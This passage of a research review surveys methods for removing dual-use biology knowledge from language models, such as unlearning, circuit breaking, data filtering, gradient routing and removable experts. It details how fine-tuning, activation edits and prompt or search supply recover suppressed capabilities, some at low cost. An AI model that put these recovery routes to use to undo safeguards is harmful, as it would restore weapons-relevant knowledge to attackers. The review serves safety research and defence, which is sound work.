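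The test works only for independent facts, so it cannot measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. It could also miss facts that a method had hidden in different parts of the network, because uncovering some of them would not uncover the others.

### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They used eight methods to remove knowledge of dual-use biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved versions at several stages, which gave them 65 models. They then ran 11 attacks on each model. Five changed only the input, and six altered the model's activations or weights. The table shows results for the best version from five of the methods. The last column is a score out of 10 for the quality of the model's conversation.

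| Method | Biology, no attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

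Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breaking, had the best balance between forgetting biology and keeping other abilities. It blocked the five input attacks well, with the best gaining only two points, but tampering gained 40. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps, on at most 128 examples, removed more than 30 points of protection from every method that left the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points.

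Tamper attack resistance was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. But the models it produced were poor at writing fluent text, so this is weak evidence about whether a useful model could resist in the same way.

Some of the fine-tuning text came from the forbidden biology papers, and the study had no control model that had never learned the subject. So few passages seem unlikely to have taught the model enough to return almost exactly to its original score, but a control would have settled whether they did.

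The results also matter for closed models, because a developer can use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might bring out. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best input attack in 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute also tried a private attack that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning recovered at least as much as that attack in 60 models. The estimate is not a guarantee, since it was too low for the other five.

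### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues tested whether these methods fail only because they imitate an oracle badly. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean, and trained an oracle on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, a process called distillation, until the two sets of probabilities barely differed. They also distilled the oracle into a fresh network with random weights.

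All three models now behaved almost identically. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean quickly, while the fresh network learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The pattern was the same when multiplication and division replaced Korean, and addition and subtraction replaced English.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that a model's behaviour doesn't determine what it has stored. The formerly bilingual model met the goal of output-based unlearning almost perfectly, yet it kept the latent capability. Imitating an oracle more closely would not fix this if the method starts from the old weights and adjusts only the model's outputs. The experiment also includes a control that most relearning tests lack.

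One possible remedy is to apply an ordinary unlearning method to a model and then distil the result into a new network. The new network learns from the first model's outputs, so it is not taught the capability that the first model suppresses. In the small models, this made relearning much slower with all three unlearning methods that the team tried, and sometimes almost as slow as for a model trained on filtered data. The outcome depended on how well the unlearned model served as a teacher. In arithmetic, RMU produced a poor teacher, with 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the best method.

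Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which they damage the unlearned model and then repair it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the network unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 restarts it from random weights. More damage slowed relearning, but repair then took more computation. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training text, whereas perfect filtering would require labeling all of it.

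The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. On Gemma-2-2B, with WMDP as the test, the method slowed relearning but lowered MMLU by 4.88 percent on average and did not clearly outperform competing methods. The team suspects that it used too little text to repair the model, only 0.015 percent of the amount in the original training data. Companies that already distil large models into cheaper ones could use much more text and would only need to add the unlearning step, but this experiment does not show that the method would work at their scale.

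### Are the recovered answers real?

Most of these studies measured recovery with multiple-choice questions, and a model can choose the right letter for the wrong reason. In 2026, a researcher examined this in six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one test, the researcher suppressed a direction in the activations of two versions. The WMDP biology score rose from 28.0 to 53.9 percent for the RMU version and from 34.3 to 57.9 percent for a variant of it. The researcher then had the models explain the answers that had changed. Only 40 to 47 percent of the explanations supported the correct answer. Others were unrelated to it, contradicted it or made no sense.

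Benchmark scores therefore overstate how much useful knowledge an attacker gets back. Łucki and colleagues similarly found that their optimized text often produced a model that could hold a conversation but gave confident, incorrect answers. However, the figure needs to be compared with the RMU models' explanations on questions they had answered correctly both before and after the intervention, where only 60 to 63 percent supported the answer. Much of the incoherence thus came from the unlearning itself, and some might disappear after gentle fine-tuning. The samples were also small.

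The finding puts an upper limit on how much knowledge these attacks recovered, but it does not show that the knowledge was gone. A model that had lost the biology could hardly give sound reasons for two fifths of its new answers. In another test, the researcher fine-tuned the RMU model on school mathematics, which contains no biology, and its WMDP score rose from 28.1 to 69.5 percent, close to the original 73.2. Its MMLU score fell slightly, so general improvement cannot explain the gain. General improvement could explain the gain in a model treated with gradient difference, whose MMLU score rose by 30 points along with its WMDP score.

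The same experiments suggest that unlearning is not simply a form of refusal. In the RMU variant, suppressing the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to zero but recovered no biology knowledge. Unlearning and refusal training may work by different mechanisms even if, as Łucki and colleagues argue, they are equally easy to undo. Unlearning can also damage refusal. One of the six models no longer refused any harmful requests, although the original had refused 98 percent.

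### Telling deletion from suppression

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, ran a more direct test inside the network. They applied 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers, not language models, to make them forget one class of image, such as birds. They identified bird-specific features in the original network's activations, then restored those features in one layer of the unlearned network and checked whether the later layers identified birds again. If so, the method had only suppressed the class.

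Most methods failed to remove the knowledge. Several networks that had recognized no birds, or almost none, recognized all of them after the features were restored. When a method reset and retrained some of the layers, the network still recognized none, which fits the results of Lee and colleagues on damaged weights.

The test is harder to interpret because a network that the team had retrained without any bird pictures also recovered, to more than 95 percent. Jang and colleagues explain that the retrained network started from one pretrained on a much larger collection of images, so it had kept features from that earlier training. This is plausible, and a useful warning about retraining that doesn't start from scratch. But the test also adds information from the original network, amplified tenfold, and part of the recovery may come from that added information.

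A comparable test for language models would have to handle knowledge that is much less clearly defined than a class of images. Failing to find the knowledge would not be enough to show that it had been removed. After unlearning with RMU, linear probes and readings of intermediate layers could not recover the answers, but fine-tuning on ten examples restored most of them.

### Making forbidden skills harder to acquire

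A model that has truly lost a skill can still learn it again. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, a proposal from September, therefore aim at future learning. During fine-tuning, each change to the weights follows the gradient, which indicates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. They prove a limit on how much one small training step can improve a forbidden skill:

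gain ≤ η × L × (size of the gradient in the directions that affect the skill) + a much smaller term

where η is the size of the step and L limits how fast the skill can change as the weights change. A model can score very low now and still have a large gradient in those directions, and ordinary unlearning does nothing to shrink it.

In one experiment, researchers took a model with about 2 billion weights that had never seen facts about 20 fictional authors. They applied four unlearning methods using a few of those facts, then fine-tuned the model on others. They scored how much of the text the model could reproduce. The score rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU. Both final scores were below the untreated model's, so unlearning had helped a little, but neither method had stopped the model from learning the facts.

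Gradient sealing first trains a disposable copy of the model on some forbidden material and records which internal units respond most. It then trains those units in the original model so that forbidden text drives their inputs far below zero. The activation functions in these models are almost flat there, so almost no gradient passes through and fine-tuning has little gradient to learn from. Other loss terms suppress forbidden answers and protect normal abilities. On WMDP and a test with fictional authors, the method resisted fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods.

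The idea addresses the weakness that the other studies exposed, but the proof covers only one small training step, and attackers can take many steps and choose their own training settings. In a preliminary experiment, blocking updates through the most sensitive tenth of the units reduced learning by only 24 percent, which suggests that the rest of the network can do much of the learning. Earlier defences also give reason for caution. Deeb and Roger tested one designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, and after a wider search of training settings they recovered as much knowledge from it as from the original model.

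### What would count as removal

Unlearning currently works best as an additional block on a closed model, where the provider can stop customers from changing the weights. It can keep the model from answering even when a jailbreak has disabled its refusals. For open-weight models, no method in these comparisons both kept the model useful and withstood fine-tuning. The main argument's strong conclusion is that only removal gives lasting assurance, but current unlearning methods offer little practical help in achieving that removal.

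A convincing demonstration that unlearning removes knowledge would start with knowledge that a large, useful model had acquired in pretraining. It would compare the unlearned model with a control trained without that material, and let independent attackers fine-tune both with whatever methods and budgets they liked. If the knowledge is gone, the two models should learn the material at the same rate. The attackers would need to test facts absent from the fine-tuning data and read the answers in full, because multiple-choice letters alone can overstate or understate what a model knows. The unlearned model should still be good at neighbouring subjects, such as the parts of virology that a doctor needs.

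The distilled Korean and arithmetic models come closest to meeting this standard, but they are tiny. Their success also came from replacing most or all of the old weights, which took a large part of the compute needed to train a new model. Unlearning was originally attractive because it was supposed to take little compute.

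## Keeping a capability from being learned

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data instead of removing the knowledge after training. For the soup model, this means deleting every page that contains the recipe before pretraining. Later fine-tuning on everyday conversations could not bring the recipe back, because the weights would never have held it. Anyone who wanted the model to know the recipe would have to find a copy and teach it to the model.

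Nobody can read billions of training documents, so a program has to choose which ones to delete. The model may still learn a lentil recipe if the program misses a Portuguese cookbook page that contains it, but if the program deletes every page about lentils, the model will know less about farming and nutrition.

### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data could keep language models with 6.9 billion weights from learning the biology that WMDP covers. Their filter first checks each document against a list of specialist terms, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91.6 percent of the pretraining documents, pass without further checks. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 examples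 to tell hazardous material from ordinary biology and other text. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train a model.

In practice, most of the filtering used only the term list. The team compared an unfiltered baseline with two filtered models. For the strongly filtered model, it deleted every document that the list flagged. This removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those in the final phase of training, when developers add more specialist and high-quality text. The weakly filtered model had the same pretraining data, but in the final phase the team kept flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless, which cut the deleted share to 4.96 percent. The team trained each model on 550 billion tokens, so it repeated some documents for the filtered ones.

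WMDP overstates what a model knows if the model can guess well, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions. One dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The other had 1,076 questions and hid the options, so the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each full answer.

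The filtered models did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the baseline but above models protected by circuit breaking. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. However, the baseline was not a strong model. The team stopped training it once it passed 50 percent on the public biology test, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model.

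### Fine-tuning a filtered model

As a harder test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the models what the filter had left out by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the hazardous subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

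These results also provide the control that many unlearning studies lacked. The filtered models learned the biology slowly from the same text, so the quick recovery after circuit breaking must have come mostly from knowledge that was already in the weights.

Filtering adds only modestly to an attacker's costs. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50. They take 305 million tokens as the upper limit for recovering the lost performance, so an attacker could reverse the filtering for under $100. Their own experiments used models that predict protein sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning these models on the missing data restored performance for about $80 even in the largest one, although the cost rose with model size.

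Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that extra computing is cheap and expect the data to be the bottleneck. Even the harmless material behind WMDP was expensive to assemble, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. To undo filtering, an attacker therefore needs a library of specialist papers, which few people could assemble, whereas almost anyone could write the ten examples of bad behaviour that are enough to remove a model's refusals.

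The filtered models had weaknesses, mainly on multiple-choice tests. The researchers searched for a change to the activations that would produce correct answers. The change they found worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when they hid the options. They suspect that it taught the model general tricks for picking an option. Showing the filtered models 16 example questions with answers also raised their scores more than it raised the scores of models with circuit breaking.

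Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to both attacks. It also kept them from using hazardous information placed in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do, and may have slowed fine-tuning slightly. The two methods fail in different ways, so combining them makes sense even for a developer who trusts the filter.

The team also tried to strengthen filtering by having a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information and adding the false versions to the training data. These did little to slow relearning, and they often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

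Filtering also seems to be better at keeping out knowledge than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that the models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than those trained on unfiltered data. Their explanation is that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular document. For example, a model can learn that a particular soup recipe needs 200 grams of lentils only from a page that gives the quantity, but it can pick up a rude tone almost anywhere.

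### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried a broader filter, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier on documents that language models wrote for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate, but running it over all the pretraining data would have cost too much. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier did almost as well.

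The ranking did not carry over to real training data. A filter that added an instructed model as a second step slightly raised scores on hazardous questions, and the small classifier worked best by itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its classifier's test score and has to train a model on the filtered data to see whether the filter works.

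The best filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop on general tests. The headline 33 percent reduction counts only accuracy above chance. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points better than guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. The effect was small, and two thirds of the measurable knowledge remained. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

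### Filtering single tokens

Suppose a long travel article includes the soup recipe in one paragraph. A document filter has to delete the whole article or keep the recipe. Rathi and Radford instead label each token, so they can filter out the paragraph and keep the rest. They tried two versions, loss masking and removal. Loss masking lets the model read the unwanted tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

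The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a proxy and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. To label tokens, they applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can interpret, to a larger model and marked the tokens that strongly activated medical features. They then trained a classifier that needed much less compute on these labels and ran it over the pretraining data.

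Filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents did for the same loss of medical ability. At 1.8 billion weights, token filtering produced the 7,000-fold compute slowdown mentioned earlier, while document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. The larger figure exceeds the range of compute the models cover, so it probably depends on extending the baseline's curve below the smallest model. Even with a large error in that estimate, token filtering would still have the larger slowdown. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

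A 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean an attacker needs 7,000 times the effort. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to match the unfiltered model. The loss-masking model needed 3 times as much as the RMU model, and the document-filtering model 1.5 times as much.

Another worry about filtering is that a model might need to know about a subject to recognize the requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. On new health questions, the token-removal model refused twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

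Their explanation is that the token-removal model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging harm. The same gap in training makes finer distinctions difficult. The filtered models' activations poorly separated neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removed both subjects would have trouble making the model treat them differently. Refusal training and filtering work well together for a developer who wants the model to refuse the whole subject. In the soup example, the model would decline to discuss the soup, and a jailbreak would produce only an invented recipe.

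### Storing knowledge where it can be deleted

Filtering depends on labels that are often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of its targets, but only 44 percent of the text it flagged was hazardous biology. Filtering also withholds the knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A modular approach trains the model on all the text but controls which weights learn from which documents, so that the developer can later delete the weights that hold the dangerous knowledge.

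Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the basic technique. In ordinary training, every document can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the training signal by a mask that depends on the document or token. In simplified form,

change to a weight = − step size × mask × gradient

where a mask of 1 lets the weight learn from that text and a mask of 0 prevents it. The researchers added extra units to a small model, routed the unwanted text to them during training, deleted them afterwards and then briefly trained the model on other text to repair the damage.

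One test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When some of the forest stories were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than filtering did. It also made the model perform worse on other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

Gradient routing can work better than filtering here because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a region has learned from labelled text, it also helps to predict similar unlabelled text. That reduces the error on the unlabelled text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn from it. In a separate model, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the activations, and that position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

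The team also routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 700 million weights. After deletion, repair and retraining on two passages of hazardous biology, the model's loss was still 0.182 higher than at the start on such text, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. Retraining on two passages is a very weak attack, so this result is better evidence that the knowledge was localized than that its removal would last.

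### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues refined the method and tested it on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each layer of a model with 254 million weights, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. Training followed three rules:

1. Text labelled as biology runs through the whole model but updates only the reserved weights.
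2. Text that is clearly about something else runs with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. At any given level of general ability, the resulting model was worse at biology than a model trained without biology articles, and also worse than one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

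After its biology knowledge was localized and deleted, the model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to return to the level of an unfiltered model. The model trained with the stricter filter also needed 92 million, the one trained with the weaker filter 85 million, and the one treated with RMU only 13 million. So in this experiment, localizing and deleting biology knowledge gave about the same protection as never training on biology.

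To measure how much knowledge leaked into the other weights, the team trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. Those 144 million unlabelled tokens taught the other weights about as much Spanish as 965,000 tokens would in ordinary training, less than 1 percent of the actual number. The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

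### GRAM

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, includes a block that does much of the processing for each token. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted subject:

block output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x)

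Here x stands for the activations entering the block, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The four subjects in the main experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The model had 800 million weights and learned from 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each subject.

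The shared weights and the virology module together predict virology text. Training on this text always updates the module but updates the shared weights only half the time. Training on general text updates the shared weights, and in a fifth of cases it also switches on a random module, so that general ability doesn't depend on which modules are present. To withhold virology, the developer deletes the virology module.

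Four modules allow 16 combinations, and a developer who relied on filtering would have to train a separate model for each. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtered models for five of these combinations, one with no restricted subject and four with one subject each. GRAM's results were close to those of the filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and it needed one training run instead of five. With all four modules on, it handled virology as well as it did with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all four fully labelled subjects active together.

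Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens recovered little more capability from GRAM than from the filtered models, but it reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method. A simpler alternative did about as well on these tests. It trains a model on general text only, then adds a small, detachable set of weights, called an adapter, for each subject. GRAM did better when the researchers combined subjects, because the adapters interfered with one another.

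GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When the team removed half the labels, filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, and both reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to exclude, where 1.0 would match a model trained on everything. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module on and reached 0.60. This is the strongest argument for the method, because real labels are never complete. However, the team removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as soup recipes in a language it handles poorly, and Roland and colleagues leave that case open.

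The team repeated the comparison on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Relative to a model of the same size trained on everything, the larger models fell further behind on virology when it was excluded, and fine-tuning recovered less. The weaker recovery is partly due to the design of the test, since the same half a million tokens are a smaller share of a larger model's training data. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, so a developer can't assume that a growing gap keeps a capable model below a fixed level of danger.

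Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied it to its production models. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would remain after the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. That training could put into the shared weights some of the knowledge held in the modules.

### Removable experts in finished models

Both gradient masking and GRAM require training a model from scratch. In October, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to get a similar separation in models that already had the knowledge (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*). They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small subnetworks (experts) and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

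Their method adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that activate more on hazardous text than on general text. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while the router learns to separate the two kinds of text. The researchers then remove the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions at several points, including after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions that exclude the life sciences.

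| Model | Original | Experts cut, RMU applied | Fine-tuned before the final cut | Fine-tuned after the cut | RMU alone, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 60.8% |

In the paper's main result, shown in the fourth column, the developer reattaches the experts, fine-tunes the full model and removes the experts again before release, which also removes much of what fine-tuning restored. Outsiders who download the public version don't have the experts, so they can only fine-tune after the removal. Fine-tuning at that stage raised scores by 22 to 35 points, even though the training text was not about biology.

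That pattern looks more like unlearning than filtering, since ordinary text did not restore the missing biology knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models. Removing the experts without the RMU step left scores between 62.9 and 70.2 percent, which confirms that much of the knowledge had stayed in the old weights. The main experiments did not include fine-tuning on hazardous text, which would presumably recover more of it. The complete treatment also lowered MMLU scores by 4 to 6 points, mostly in subjects close to biology.

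The method is still useful to a company that wants to keep a full version of a model for vetted users and release a weaker one. It also worked on larger and more capable models than those in the other experiments. But its success does not show that knowledge can be collected into one place after a model has learned it.

### Loss, proxies and real danger

Most of the modular and token-filtering results measure how well a model predicts text, which can give very different results from testing its knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about 1 billion weights. After fine-tuning on just 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models tested with a set of questions withstood fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens.

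The models and subjects differ, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the gap. A model trained on educational web pages can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, without learning much medicine. Its loss can therefore return to the old level without the knowledge returning, and a model with a high loss may still be able to do something dangerous.

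Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to slow relearning. While training the model on filtered text, they followed every fiftieth step with one that made it worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. The finished model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its loss on general text barely changed. The advantage grew with model size. Still, 2 million tokens is very little fine-tuning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for caution, which is that leaving out all the harmful text does not by itself determine how fast a model can learn it later.

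None of these studies tested whether a person could carry out a dangerous task with the model's help. They used medicine, Wikipedia biology, Spanish, Lisp and multiple-choice questions as stand-ins, and the largest model trained on filtered data from the start had 6.9 billion weights. Medicine is a much larger subject than the knowledge a developer would want to withhold. With a narrower target, there is less text to delete but there are fewer examples for training a classifier, and a few missed documents could matter more.

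### What developers disclose

Leading developers filter their training data. Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as evidence that the practice is spreading. But O'Brien and colleagues looked at such statements in 2025 and found none that gave precise details of what the developer filtered, how it did so, how much it removed or how it checked the result.

Two reports from 2026 are no more specific about weapons. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes filtering for "certain personal information and other sensitive data" in a passage about privacy. The released Gemma 4 model scored 78.9 percent on WMDP's biology questions in Jin and colleagues' tests, so any filtering had left most of that material in place. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists removing personal data, sexual content and duplicates, and mentions detecting individual harms as future work.

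Developers of specialized biology models have been more open about what they exclude from training data. Maiwald and colleagues note that the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, which model genomes and proteins respectively, state which broad groups of viral data they left out. Outsiders can then test the claim and measure the effect of the omission. They can't do this for most language models, so their only evidence that a capability is missing is the model's behaviour.

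## Whether a missing capability can be rebuilt

A model that never learned the soup recipe may still be able to give it to a user. The user can paste the cookbook page into the prompt, or the model can find the page with a search tool. A capable model might also work out the recipe from what it knows about lentils, stock and spices. Even a perfect filter does not prevent this, because it removes only the text that states the recipe.

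Researchers have tested supplied passages and inference from scattered hints, though only with simple tasks. What they say about search rests mainly on argument.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous knowledge supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers used to create WMDP. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the questions, and "open-book", with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

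When given the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. Models with circuit breaking did badly even though the answer was in the prompt. The difference makes sense, since circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any text on the subject, while filtering doesn't affect a model's ability to read it.

No defence held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract. Combining filtering with circuit breaking didn't help, probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the abstract supplies what the filter left out. In principle, an attacker needs only enough fine-tuning to restore the model's ability to read normally, which is far less than it would take to teach the model biology.

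The test measures reading comprehension, since its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. It shows that a filtered model can understand text about a forbidden subject, but not that the model could turn a set of papers into a workable plan, so it is limited evidence of danger.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could make use of the same weakness by connecting the filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user is logged in.

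A year before this experiment, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that no removal method could prevent such a result. Their purely conceptual argument divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest facts, and theorems, which a model can build from axioms. In their example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

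Suppose a developer forbids the subject of tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognize zebras, and it still knows what a cat is. A user can therefore define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning and write it as

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

where M is the original model, M′ is the model after removal, and X is the forbidden material. With the right prompt, the second model behaves like the first. A model that never saw a tiger is the best result that any unlearning method could achieve, so a better method would not help. They conclude that a provider also has to filter what goes into and comes out of the model.

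A developer could teach the model that a subject is off limits, but would have to foresee the harmful uses. A malicious user can also learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

How much the argument matters in practice depends on how much the user has to supply. The definition of a tiger is short, and anyone can write it. If describing a dangerous procedure required knowing most of it already, the model would add little. Cases are worrying when a brief description leads to a long and useful answer, as when a cook asks for a thick, smoky red lentil soup and gets a full recipe. Shumailov and colleagues give no way to tell in advance which subjects allow this, and they note that it is hard to predict what a model can infer from harmless facts.

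### Knowledge found by search

The open-book test covers only part of a search, because the researchers gave each model the right abstract. An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, has to think of a suitable query, choose reliable documents and notice what they leave out. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often stopped behaving safely once they had retrieval tools, but they did not run a search experiment themselves.

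They also played the problem down, reasoning that if a model can find something with a search engine, a person could too, so the model offers limited extra help. O'Brien (2026), writing in the autumn, no longer accepts this argument, which he thinks he based too much on the chatbots of mid-2025. Although he can program, he gets "tremendous uplift" from agents that automate his experiments around the clock.

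One researcher's experience with code does undermine the earlier reasoning, even though it does not measure risk in biology, because an agent can contribute labour as well as information. A person might find 50 papers but never get through them, whereas an agent could read them all in an afternoon.

Search also has limits that don't depend on the model. It can't find a recipe that nobody has published. The provider of a closed model can also log each query and block some of the results. But someone who runs an open-weight model privately can connect it to any search engine or collection of documents, with nobody monitoring its use.

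Such a collection can be fairly large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, can take in a million tokens at once, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Based on the fine-tuning figures in *Deep Ignorance*, the WMDP biology papers average roughly 6,200 tokens, so about 160 of them would fit in one prompt. The open-book test provided one abstract per question, so it doesn't show whether a model can make good use of that much specialist text.

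### Knowledge inferred from what remains

A filter might delete every statement of a fact but leave many documents that hint at it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether a model could put such hints together during training. The paper calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is "out-of-context" because the hints appear only in the training data, not in the prompt.

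In one task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and five places named only by number, such as "City 50337". The five places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized. Each hidden place had 5,045 training examples, none of which identified it. They then asked the model questions such as which country City 50337 is in and what people commonly eat there.

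The fine-tuned models answered correctly more often than a baseline, which the researchers set by asking the same kinds of question about the wrong hidden places, to allow for a model that often names Paris whatever the question. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, without letting the model reason step by step, the model essentially failed. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably worked out the cities during training rather than recalling and combining examples when asked. A filter that judges one document at a time would have found nothing to remove.

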